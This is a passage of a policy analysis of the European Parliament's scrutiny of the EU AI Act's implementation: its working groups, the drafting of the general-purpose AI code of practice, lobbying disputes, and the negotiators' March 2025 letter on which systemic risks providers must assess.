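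Officials may speak more frankly in private about staff shortages or difficult companies. But members can't easily quote a promise made in a private meeting, and journalists can't check whether the Commission kept it. Guests and national parliaments have published more detailed accounts of some meetings than the European Parliament has.

### The groups on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

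IMCO's coordinators created the DMA group on 12 September 2022. The DMA's rapporteur, the German conservative Andreas Schwab, chairs it, and its first members were the shadow rapporteurs and the rapporteurs of associated committees, according to the European Parliament's *Working Group on the Implementation of the Digital Markets Act*. The DSA's rapporteur, the Danish social democrat Christel Schaldemose, chairs the DSA group. Both groups belong to IMCO alone, though members of other committees sit on them. The AI group has two parent committees and so needs two chairs.

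The AI group started faster than the older DMA and DSA groups. It held its second meeting within six weeks, and probably had to, because the experts drafting the code of practice were due to finish in spring 2025. The DMA group took a year from its creation to reach its fourth meeting. Agence Europe's *Christel Schaldemose updates European Parliament after first meeting of working group* reported that the DSA group first met on 21 March 2023 and expected its next meeting in July or September.

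By early 2026 the older groups were questioning companies about particular products. In January and February the DMA group held separate meetings on Amazon, Microsoft and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. On 4 February the DSA group heard the Commission, the Irish platform regulator and Meta on the protection of children, which let members compare their accounts. The European Parliament's *Working Group on the Implementation of the Digital Services Act* reports that members doubted that special accounts for teenagers were adequate. The AI group spent its meeting that day on a draft code and a proposed law. It had no enforcement cases against AI model providers to examine, because the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers over them.

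The DMA group also has a clearer route to a formal result. It has sent a letter to the Commission's vice-presidents, and in February 2026 Schwab told IMCO that members were working on a resolution about enforcement that drew directly on the group's findings. The AI group's work could inform a resolution in the same way, but members from two lead committees would want a say in the text.

IMCO has since reused the model, forming a group with the trade committee on the EU's ban on products made with forced labour. The group first met in December 2025, two years before most of that law applies, according to the European Parliament's *Subject files*.

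### Exchanges with national parliaments

The Commission and the member states share enforcement of the Act, which Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. This limits what the European Parliament can find out, because national ministers and regulators answer, directly or indirectly, to national parliaments and not to it. The working group has twice invited members of national parliaments to Brussels.

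The first exchange took place on 8 December 2025. The Senato della Repubblica's *Democrazia, innovazione e legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), an Italian parliamentary briefing, includes a draft programme for a closed meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The programme listed three 45-minute panels, only one of them on enforcing the AI Act. The Dutch delegation's report, *Verslag van een interparlementaire uitwisseling* (2025), published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer), nevertheless names the invited speakers and summarises their remarks.

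Several delegations feared that the Commission's proposal to amend the Act would delay the rules for high-risk AI and leave small companies uncertain about the law. Both speakers on the enforcement panel, officials who would have to help implement the Act, defended the proposal to the national parliamentarians. Jean Carberry, who represents Ireland on the AI Board, warned that member states risked chaos on the first day without more time to build up their regulators. Katinka Clausdatter Worsøe of the Danish representation in Brussels called the changes technical.

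Participants got practical information about how to organise supervision. Ireland planned to give the task to thirteen existing regulators, with a central AI office to advise them. Denmark also relied on its sectoral regulators, with a digital agency coordinating them. Several saw these as possible models for their own countries.

The second exchange, on 15 April 2026, was part of two "AI Days" that also included two meetings between committees of the European and national parliaments, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026). Its main subject was regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI systems under a regulator's guidance before selling them.

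Since August 2025, each member state had been required to name a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale, as its single point of contact for the Act. Benifei said that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, and that Austria and Croatia had not named any authority. He asked the visitors how closely their parliaments had supervised these choices, and whether the new authorities had enough money and independence.

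Keuten, who represented the Belgian Chamber, reported mixed answers. Lithuania had already put sandboxes into law, with legal help for selected companies that test their systems in real conditions. In Belgium, Keuten said, politicians were mostly promising to study the idea. Portugal had chosen its telecoms regulator, but a Portuguese member said it did not yet have the necessary expertise. An Italian member admitted that parliamentarians found it hard to know what progress their own country had made.

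These meetings let the European Parliament collect information that the Commission may not have or may not share. Members of national parliaments can act more directly, by questioning a minister about a missing authority or voting to fund it. Both exchanges ended with remarks from the co-chairs and no joint conclusions, so any follow-up depended on the individual parliaments.

National parliaments could also have some indirect influence over general-purpose models through their governments' seats on the AI Board and votes on implementing acts. Each can ask its minister what the Board discussed or how the country's officials intend to vote. In April, a Polish member made a related request, that national parliaments regularly receive information from the Board.

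Closer involvement can also lead national parliaments to write their own rules. A French member told the meeting that the French Senate had passed a bill that would presume, under certain conditions, that an AI provider had used a copyrighted work. France's Council of State had found the bill compatible with the AI Act because rules of evidence are a national matter. Benifei took no position on the bill's content but objected to separate national solutions. He argued that applying the AI Act quickly and thoroughly would protect copyright better. McNamara warned against repeating the uneven enforcement of the EU's data protection law.

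## The Parliament's access to the drafting of the code

Neither Article 56 nor the AI Office's procedure gave the Parliament a role in drafting the code of practice. Members could read each draft once the Commission had published it. In December 2024, shortly before the second draft came out, the working group met the experts writing the code.

### How the experts wrote the code

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited outsiders to take part in drafting the code. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry organisations, civil society, rights-holders, academics and independent experts. Politicians do not fit any of these categories. The European Commission gave applicants until 25 August and planned to have a code by April 2025. It also ran a public consultation, which drew more than 430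 responses.

Almost 1,000 people joined the first online plenary on 30 September, according to the consultancy Publyon. The work then moved to four thematic working groups, which were unrelated to the Parliament's. One dealt with transparency and copyright, one with assessing systemic risks, one with reducing those risks by technical means, and one with reducing them through company governance.

The AI Office appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups. They were responsible for synthesising the submitted comments under the procedure in the European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*. Participants did not vote on the text, so in practice the chairs decided which comments changed it.

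The chairs presented a first draft on 14 November 2024 and discussed it in the thematic groups the following week. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants could speak, put questions to the chairs and answer polls. They also sent 354 written comments. The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. The third was due in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March. By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

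Some groups also met the chairs separately. The table draws on the Commission's announcements and on *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl.

| Who | Place in the thematic groups | Separate meetings with the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Yes | Workshops before and after the first draft, and another planned for January 2025 |
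| Civil society | Yes | One workshop, after the third draft |
| Member states | Yes | Two AI Board meetings, on 27 November and 10 December 2024, and a workshop planned for January 2025 |
| Members of the Parliament | None announced | Meeting with the working group on 11 December 2024 |

National governments therefore had better access to the chairs than the Parliament did. The Commission could justify this by citing the AI Board's formal role under the Act, but the Act did not prevent the AI Office from inviting members of the Parliament more often.

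### The July 2024 letter

Before the open call, the Commission seems to have planned a narrower process. In early July 2024, seven members of the Parliament wrote to object that it intended to "initially involve only interested providers" of general-purpose models.

Publyon's *EU Digital Policy Update* describes the letter as unpublished and names two signatories: Benifei and Axel Voss, a German conservative who had been a shadow rapporteur on the Act. The Dutch technology site Computable adds Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, and says the seven signatories ranged from the left to the centre-right and included several other negotiators of the Act. Despite this cross-party support, the letter was not a position of the Parliament.

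Members argued that companies could define the practices they would later have to follow. They asked for an "inclusive process" with companies, civil society, academics and other interested parties, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). They also expected other countries to copy the code, so a code written by the dominant companies could do damage outside Europe too. In the passages ANSA quotes, they did not ask for a role for the Parliament itself.

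Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, replied that participation would be based on an open call. Bertuzzi (2024) reported the reply on 11 July in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* and expected the call as early as the following week. The call came on 30 July and covered all the groups that the members had mentioned. ANSA (2024) described this as a turning point.

The letter clearly obtained a commitment from Breton, but it is harder to show that it changed the Commission's plan. If the call could have gone out within a week or so, officials had probably started preparing it before the letter arrived. The word "initially" also suggests that the Commission had meant to bring in other groups later. Publyon mentions a Euractiv report from the same month that the AI Office planned to consult civil society, and Article 56 already allowed civil society to support the process.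 Because of the letter, other groups most likely came in earlier, or on more equal terms, than they otherwise would have. Only an internal plan from before the letter could show whether this happened.

The open call let everyone take part from the beginning, but providers still received special treatment. In August 2024, an opinion article in Euronews pointed out that the AI Office was inviting them to additional workshops, and predicted that they would still dominate the process. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) says the draft drew on both the public consultation and a dedicated workshop with providers.

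### The requests of October 2024

The chairs were already at work when the Parliament's working group first met the AI Office on 24 October. *European Commission to brief EU lawmakers on AI Act's implementation progress* (Bertuzzi, 2024) describes the meeting as the first formal update the Commission had given members on applying the Act. The agenda also included the guidelines on banned practices and a voluntary scheme for companies that wanted to comply early, so only part of the meeting could be spent on the code.

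Members asked for the list of participants and wanted to give the chairs their views once the first draft was out. Benifei told Bertuzzi that mistakes at this early stage could be "disastrous".

The AI Office met the request for a discussion with the chairs, though late. On 11 December the chairs and vice-chairs presented the work of each thematic group to the members. The first draft was by then almost four weeks old, and participants had finished sending written comments on 28 November. The second draft came out eight days after the meeting. Bertuzzi (2024) had noted in *EU’s draft AI-model code of practice to be discussed on Dec. 11* that the chairs would be about to finalise that draft when they met the members. They could still have changed a clause or two in response to members, but probably not the structure of the text. Members had also hoped to meet Virkkunen, the new commissioner,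 but that meeting was postponed to January.

Outsiders saw the working group as a way to reach the drafters. The group received a letter about the code dated 10 December, the day before the chairs came. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) later cited it as evidence that the working group itself had strongly criticised the code, but the group had received that earlier letter, not written it. Benifei's reports to committee are much better evidence of what members thought.

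There is no public sign that members ever received the list of participants. Others who asked for it had little success. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she requested a full list and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher in Florence, turned to EU rules on access to documents to find out which civil society groups had taken part.

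The request mattered because the seven members had asked in July for a balanced process, and without the names no one outside the AI Office could check whether the open call had produced one.

### What members said about the first and second drafts

Benifei reported to IMCO on 12 December 2024, the day after the meeting with the chairs. He said that some measures in the first draft needed to be "clarified and strengthened", according to Stieffatre, in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. The working group had three main points:

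- Providers should have to share information that lets others assess a model's biases and its compliance with data protection law.
- The chairs should clarify the method for deciding what counts as a systemic risk.
- The second draft should oblige providers to have an independent expert assess systemic risks and the measures against them.

The request for an independent expert was the most ambitious, because it asked the chairs to use the code to settle a question that the Parliament had left open in the law.

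Benifei also raised the issue of support for small companies and said stakeholders needed more time to review the second draft, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 16 December 2024* (2024). Participants got almost four weeks for it, compared with two for the first draft, but the period included Christmas, so the Commission may only have been allowing for the holidays.

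The criticisms about transparency and resources that IMCO heard in January 2025 did not concern the code. Benifei criticised transparency around the guidelines on banned practices, and thought the Commission was paying too little attention there to stakeholders' concerns about harm to individuals. Schwab wanted more officials to enforce the Digital Markets Act, as Stieffatre reported.

The working group's first reported comments on the second draft came on 17 February (the Parliament dates its recording to the 18th), when Benifei briefed IMCO again. He still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about access to the information for companies further down the supply chain, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has its own duties under the Act, and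 it will struggle to explain why the tool rejects certain applicants if it does not know what went into the model.

The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025) lists further objections:

- The draft did not require providers to assess effects on fundamental rights or the environment.
- Its definition of a serious incident did not fully match the one in the Act.
- It was unclear whether it fitted the requirements of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, for proving that a provider had processed personal data lawfully.

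Members had got some of what they wanted in December. They had asked for a clearer method, and Benifei acknowledged that the second draft classified systemic risks in a more structured way. But the new classification made some of their main concerns voluntary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it separated the risks that providers had to address, such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

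None of this shows that the Parliament caused the chairs to change the classification. They had 354 written comments on the first draft, and many participants wanted clearer definitions. Others also advocated transparency. On the day of Benifei's February briefing, organisations of authors and performers wrote to Virkkunen that the second draft showed too little progress and ignored their comments, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *AI Code of Practice* (2025).

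The February comments also came late, a month after the deadline for written comments. According to the European Commission, participants in the code could comment until 31 January on the public summary of training data, which the AI Office was designing separately. The third draft was due in the same week as Benifei's briefing. If it had come out on time, the chairs could hardly have used his remarks, but the delay gave them about three more weeks.

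### The dispute over providers' privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. They found that the AI Office had invited model providers to workshops with the chairs and excluded some 350 other organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the providers reportedly invited.

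The other organisations had only large online meetings. Participants submitted questions through an app beforehand and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources said that it sometimes avoided controversial questions. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes fell before they had seen the document under discussion. The Commission, by contrast, said that participants could give verbal feedback and question the chairs.

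The two accounts also conflict over the minutes of the provider workshops. In December 2024 the Commission promised to share them with everyone in the plenary, to keep the process transparent. Sources told the two campaign groups that participants never received them. If so, the Commission failed to provide the one safeguard that would have let others see and answer the companies' requests.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, with a few dozen companies to hundreds of other organisations, but they could talk to the chairs in small workshops without having to win a vote on which questions the chairs would answer.

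There are also sensible reasons for meeting providers separately, since they know how their models work and a code they did not sign would have achieved little. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the process could be seen as a compromise, in which civil society got a place the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access. These reasons justify the separate workshops, but not withholding the minutes or leaving civil society's own workshop until after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said participants learned at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

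It is harder to prove that access changed the text. The strongest evidence in the investigation is that Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and that the third draft made it one. But they made the request in papers sent to member states, so they may have succeeded through governments rather than the workshops. They also had far more staff than the civil society groups, and political support from Washington. Two campaigners against corporate lobbying wrote the investigation, and several of their sources were anonymous.

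The groups also criticised Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had a contract to promote Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the Centre. Sources said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, which could have affected what the chairs noticed among hundreds of submissions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties were not illegal and were not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem.

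The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the groups' request for comment before publication. Euronews reported that the groups took the question of the consultants to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) records their claim that the Commission had still not responded to their concerns. The Commission's public description of the process emphasises the number of participants, submissions and workshops. Those figures show that many people took part, which the campaigners never disputed, but not who spoke to the chairs directly or how often.

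The complaints continued as the experts finished the code. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and had given them exclusive access to the latest version. The latest public draft was still the third, which a group of current and former members of the Parliament had protested against in March.

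## The March 2025 letter against the third draft

The chairs published the third draft of the code of practice on 11 March 2025. It listed systemic risks that providers had to assess and others, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy, that they could consider. On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen that legislators had never meant assessing these risks to be optional. They asked her to reject the final version, if necessary, if it did not reflect the Act.

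### The two lists of risks

Appendix 1.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess:

- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which include making such weapons much easier to build
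- harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts people's decisions, especially over a long conversation, and causes serious harm on a large scale
- loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee a model that acts autonomously

Appendix 1.2 lists other risks "for potential consideration". Its examples for fundamental rights are risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination and privacy, as well as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. Its examples for society as a whole include risks to democratic processes, financial stability and the environment, as well as hateful or false content. The appendix also lists major accidents and threats to critical sectors.

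The letter's signatories complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". The drafters' own summary encouraged that description by referring to "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The commitment itself was stricter, because under Measure II.3.1 a provider that could reasonably foresee another systemic risk "shall additionally select" it if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

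The provider itself, though, would judge whether a risk was foreseeable and whether it was specific to advanced capabilities. A company whose model gives millions of people false answers about an election could easily foresee the problem, but if older models make the same mistakes, it could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further. It would have to explain its selection of risks in a report to the AI Office, which could disagree. If someone deliberately used the model to manipulate voters, part of the problem would probably count as harmful manipulation, which the company would have to assess anyway.

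After assessing the four listed risks, providers also had to define measurable levels of risk for each one, including at least one level they would treat as unacceptable. The chairs made such levels optional for all other risks.

The third draft strengthened the requirement for independent outside assessors, which the Parliament's working group had wanted since December. However, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a briefing by the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, pointed out that assessors only had to examine the risks a provider had identified, not check whether it had missed any.

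In *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, the Fortune article that first published the letter in full, Meyer (2025) reports that the earlier drafts were broader. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced it with large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. Both also included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list and kept manipulation, but no longer mentioned democracy.

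### Who signed the letter

| Signatory | Political group | Role in negotiating the Act | Position in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei | Social democrats | Rapporteur | Member |
| Axel Voss | Centre-right EPP | Shadow rapporteur in LIBE, rapporteur in JURI | Member |
| Svenja Hahn | Liberals (Renew) | Shadow rapporteur in IMCO | Member |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens | Shadow rapporteur in IMCO | Member |
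| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens | Shadow rapporteur in LIBE | Member |
| Deirdre Clune | Centre-right EPP | Shadow rapporteur in IMCO | Former member |
| Petar Vitanov | Social democrats | Shadow rapporteur in LIBE | Former member |
| Carme Artigas | None | Negotiator for the Council during Spain's presidency | Former member of the Spanish government |

Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* and Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* both reported that seven MEPs wrote the letter. Their counts seem to include the two former members and leave out Artigas. Agence Europe also dated the letter to the end of the previous week. Bertuzzi's (2025) *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* reported on the morning of 25 March that the signatories had sent it that day, and Meyer gave the same date.

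Benifei signed as the Act's rapporteur. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the Parliament's working group with him, did not sign, so the letter did not come from the group. It was also not a position of the Parliament, which had not voted on it.

Tudorache, the Act's other rapporteur, did not sign either. He had left the Parliament, but so had Clune and Vitanov, who did sign. Nobody signed from The Left or from the groups to the right of the EPP. The signatories still came from four groups that often disagree about regulating technology companies, and Artigas had negotiated for the Council opposite the other seven. Together they could plausibly claim to know what the Parliament and the Council had agreed, though Artigas no longer represented any government.

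### The Act's purpose and its definition of systemic risk

The signatories wrote that the Act's "entire purpose" was to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and cited Article 1(1). That article also lists improving the internal market and supporting innovation as aims. The drafters had copied all of these aims into the code's preamble and promised to interpret the code in accordance with them.

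Article 1 clearly makes protecting fundamental rights one of the Act's main aims, but it does not specify which chapter should protect them. The Act also protects them through its bans on certain practices and its rules for high-risk systems. A court would use Article 1 to choose between possible readings of a more specific provision, here the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

The signatories called the definition "crystal clear" and quoted its list of interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Their quotation left out most of the definition, which sets three conditions:

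- The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to one of the listed interests.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it.

The drafters relied on the first condition. Article 55 requires providers to assess "systemic risks", so it covers harm to fundamental rights only if that harm meets the definition. The signatories avoided the main argument against them by quoting selectively.

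"Specific" is hard to interpret because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sets out three ways to read the condition.

On the narrowest reading, a whole category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Very few categories would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. This reading would also undermine the drafters' mandatory list.

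A second reading compares an advanced model's risks with those of an older one. A risk is systemic if the advanced model adds to it, for example by giving a would-be attacker much more help with a biological weapon. Discrimination against job applicants is therefore not a systemic risk if both models discriminate equally, however many people it affects.

The third reading is the broadest, because the capability only has to be present in the most advanced models, even if simpler models have it too. Producing text would count, so discrimination and large-scale false information could both be systemic risks. This is close to what the signatories wanted.

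Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a more open definition, but concluded that the second reading prevails. They argued that the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the Act meant something as ordinary as producing text. They also cited a similar interpretation in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models.

The second reading does not entirely exclude fundamental rights. CDT cited research on African American English, a dialect associated with descendants of enslaved people in the United States. It found that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of the dialect even as they understood it better. This means that a provider cannot dismiss discrimination without testing its model, though a finding about one form of prejudice does not prove that all discrimination by AI models is a systemic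 risk.

The condition about the EU market raises a similar problem. If "market" refers only to commercial interests, discrimination may have too little measurable effect to qualify. Hacker and colleagues preferred a broader interpretation, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market. The definition partly supports this interpretation, since it includes harm to fundamental rights as a possible cause of a market impact.

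### Recital 110

The signatories had better support in recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the AI Act in which legislators explain their reasons. It gives examples of systemic risks, including harm to democratic processes, discriminatory content, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

The signatories quoted these examples in a footnote but left out a passage in the middle. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on a model for designing proteins, points out that the recital also names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the ways AI can make weapons easier to develop.

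The recital therefore lists both weapons and discrimination without ranking them. This supports the signatories' broader objection, which Bertuzzi reported, that the draft's hierarchy of risks contradicted the Act.

However, a recital cannot override an article. The Court of Justice held in Nilsson (C-162/97, 1998) that a law's preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. If Article 3(65) excludes a risk, recital 110 cannot bring it back in. But Article 3(65) is ambiguous, and judges often use recitals to choose between readings.

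The same recital also says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, which both sides could use. Hacker and colleagues took the reference to capabilities as support for comparing levels of risk. CDT emphasised reach and argued that a model underlying many products amplifies existing risks even if it creates no new ones. On either view, legislators who gave discrimination as an example of systemic risk probably did not expect providers to ignore it routinely.

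### Which models, and which risks

The signatories argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models count as posing systemic risk with the question of which risks providers must assess. Capability matters when classifying models under Article 51. But once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, they argued, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks unrelated to how advanced it is.

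This fits the part of Article 51 that lets the Commission designate a model for its impact. Suppose the Commission designated a fairly ordinary model because a large part of the EU's population used it. Under the third draft, the provider would have to assess the four mandatory risks, which might have little to do with the reason for the designation. The provider could set aside most risks that came from the number of users, because they were not specific to advanced capabilities.

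CDT found a related inconsistency. Providers must report serious incidents, which under the Act include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the draft, a provider could have had to report such a breach without having had to look for the risk beforehand.

But the link to capabilities comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, not from the drafters or Article 51. Hacker and colleagues agreed with the signatories that the two questions should be separate, and blamed the Act for mixing them. They recommended that legislators define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models the duties cover. The signatories, who had negotiated the Act, were asking the drafters to correct a weakness in it.

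### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The signatories also compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act. Under that law, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has additional duties, including assessing four groups of risks: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, public health and minors. A platform cannot leave out fundamental rights on the grounds that smaller platforms cause the same harm. The signatories argued that AI models should be treated in the same way, and that once the Commission had designated a model, there was no need to narrow its risks further by severity or significance.

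The comparison shows that such a system is workable, but the two laws use different wording. The Digital Services Act lists systemic risks without defining the term in general. As Hacker and colleagues observed, it also has no equivalent of the AI Act's conditions about the most advanced models and the EU market. A provider could cite the comparison in its own favour, since the Parliament and the Council had adopted the Digital Services Act two years earlier and knew how to write a list of mandatory risks. For the AI Act, they instead wrote a definition with conditions, one of which is a "significant impact".

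### Whether a code may narrow the law

The signatories argued that narrowing the Act through a code was "dangerous, undemocratic" and created legal uncertainty. They cited case C-355/10, which the Parliament had won against the Council.

That case concerned EU operations to guard the sea borders. The Council had used a power to supplement the Schengen Borders Code, the law on crossing the EU's borders, to adopt rules on stopping ships and on where to take the people found on board. The Council was the defendant and the Commission intervened on its side, but the Court of Justice of the EU annulled the Council's decision in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012). According to the blog Migrants at Sea, the Court found that giving border guards such enforcement powers involved political choices for the legislature. The Council of the EU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September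 2012* (2012), a note from its lawyers to member states, treats the ruling as one about essential and non-essential elements.

The legislature cannot delegate decisions on the essential elements of a law. Whether AI companies must check their most powerful models for discrimination could well be one of these political decisions.

But the Council's decision was a binding measure adopted under a delegated power, while the code is voluntary and cannot change Article 55. The judgment therefore does not apply directly to the code, which the Parliament probably could not have challenged in court. The argument also depends on how one reads the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). If it already excludes most risks to fundamental rights, the drafters were applying the legislature's choice rather than replacing it.

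The signatories could have argued more directly from Article 56 of the AI Act, which requires a code to cover the duties in Article 55. A code that left out some systemic risks would be inadequate, whether or not anyone had delegated an essential choice. The signatories came close to this argument when they asked Virkkunen to reject an unsuitable code, which the Commission had the power to do.

### How much the negotiators' word counts

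The signatories wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". Such a statement has little legal weight. EU judges interpret a law from its wording, context and purpose, and sometimes from documents that legislators produced while writing it. In Antonissen (C-292/89), decided in 1991, the Court refused to rely on a declaration recorded in the Council's minutes when it adopted a law, because the law's text did not refer to it. The AI Act's negotiators wrote their letter 15 months after their deal, so it would probably count for even less.

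Courts have good reasons for this caution, since negotiators can remember a compromise differently, or accept vague wording because each side hopes to interpret it its own way later. The public cannot check the signatories' account because the trilogue took place behind closed doors. The negotiators who did not sign, and the governments that had wanted lighter rules for models, might have given a different account. Recital 110 is better evidence of what legislators intended, because both institutions approved it as part of the Act.

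The letter carried more weight politically. Five sitting members from four groups had publicly accused the Commission of overseeing an undemocratic process, and the Commission would need the Parliament's support for later changes to its digital laws. Artigas's signature also made it harder to dismiss the complaint as the Parliament trying to win back what it had lost to the Council.

### The case for a short mandatory list

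The drafters explained that they had narrowed the first list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but "better addressed" by the AI Act's rules on systems or by other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They also wanted to avoid committing to too small a set of risks, or to unsuitable ways of assessing them, while so much was uncertain. The optional list left room for additions.

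There is a practical case for this approach. Before releasing a model, a provider can test whether it finds security flaws. But whether the model discriminates often depends on who uses it and for what, which a bank or employer may know better than the provider. If providers had to assess every possible social harm in the same depth, they might write long reports on all of them and give less attention to the rarer risks that could cause mass casualties.

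CDT argued that the other laws leave too many gaps. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not cover every product built on a powerful model, and a company that builds such a product can do little about bias inherited from the model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from the largest platforms and search engines, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The data protection regulation applies to many models, but authorities were still working out how.

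Microsoft's position paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, proposed an even shorter mandatory list of three risks, with harmful manipulation moved to the optional ones. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends on how companies deploy a model, is hard to measure in the model itself and is already covered by the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. It also wanted outside assessments to be optional. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

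The distinction between models and systems is useful, but it does not justify everything on the optional list. Microsoft itself gave child sexual abuse material as an example of unsuitable training data that a provider can identify at the model level. The drafters listed "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk, but left discrimination on the optional list.

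Other companies had different objections. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, repeated concerns about the mandatory list that it had raised since the first draft. It wanted companies free to focus on more immediate risks instead of predicting what AI would look like years later. Twelve digital industry associations considered the third draft encouraging but still too burdensome, especially its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

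Some safety researchers liked the resulting structure. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos praised the final code, which kept the same four risks that providers must always manage. He thought its lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies were the best he had seen. This is a good argument for requiring detailed work on those four risks, but it does not show that providers should be free to ignore the others. The drafters could have required measurable risk levels for the four and still made every provider look for threats to fundamental rights.

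### The civil society letter

Sixteen organisations and individuals also wrote to Virkkunen after the negotiators' letter became public. *Civil society's urgent warning* asked for the mandatory list to include child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights. Its signatories included 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, CDT Europe, the European Writers' Council and The Future Society.

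They were more specific than the negotiators about the practical effects. They argued that under the third draft, providers would choose from a list of risks when they should be investigating what their models could do. Companies further down the supply chain would have to deal with whatever the provider had left out, and might not receive the information they needed.

They also answered the drafters' argument, made in the explanatory material, that providers could comply more easily if the code built on safety frameworks many companies already used. They replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited made no serious attempt to cover human rights or child sexual abuse material. They added that risks to fundamental rights also depend on how a provider trains and fine-tunes a model, and cited a list of hazards by MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as evidence that providers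 could identify such risks in practice.

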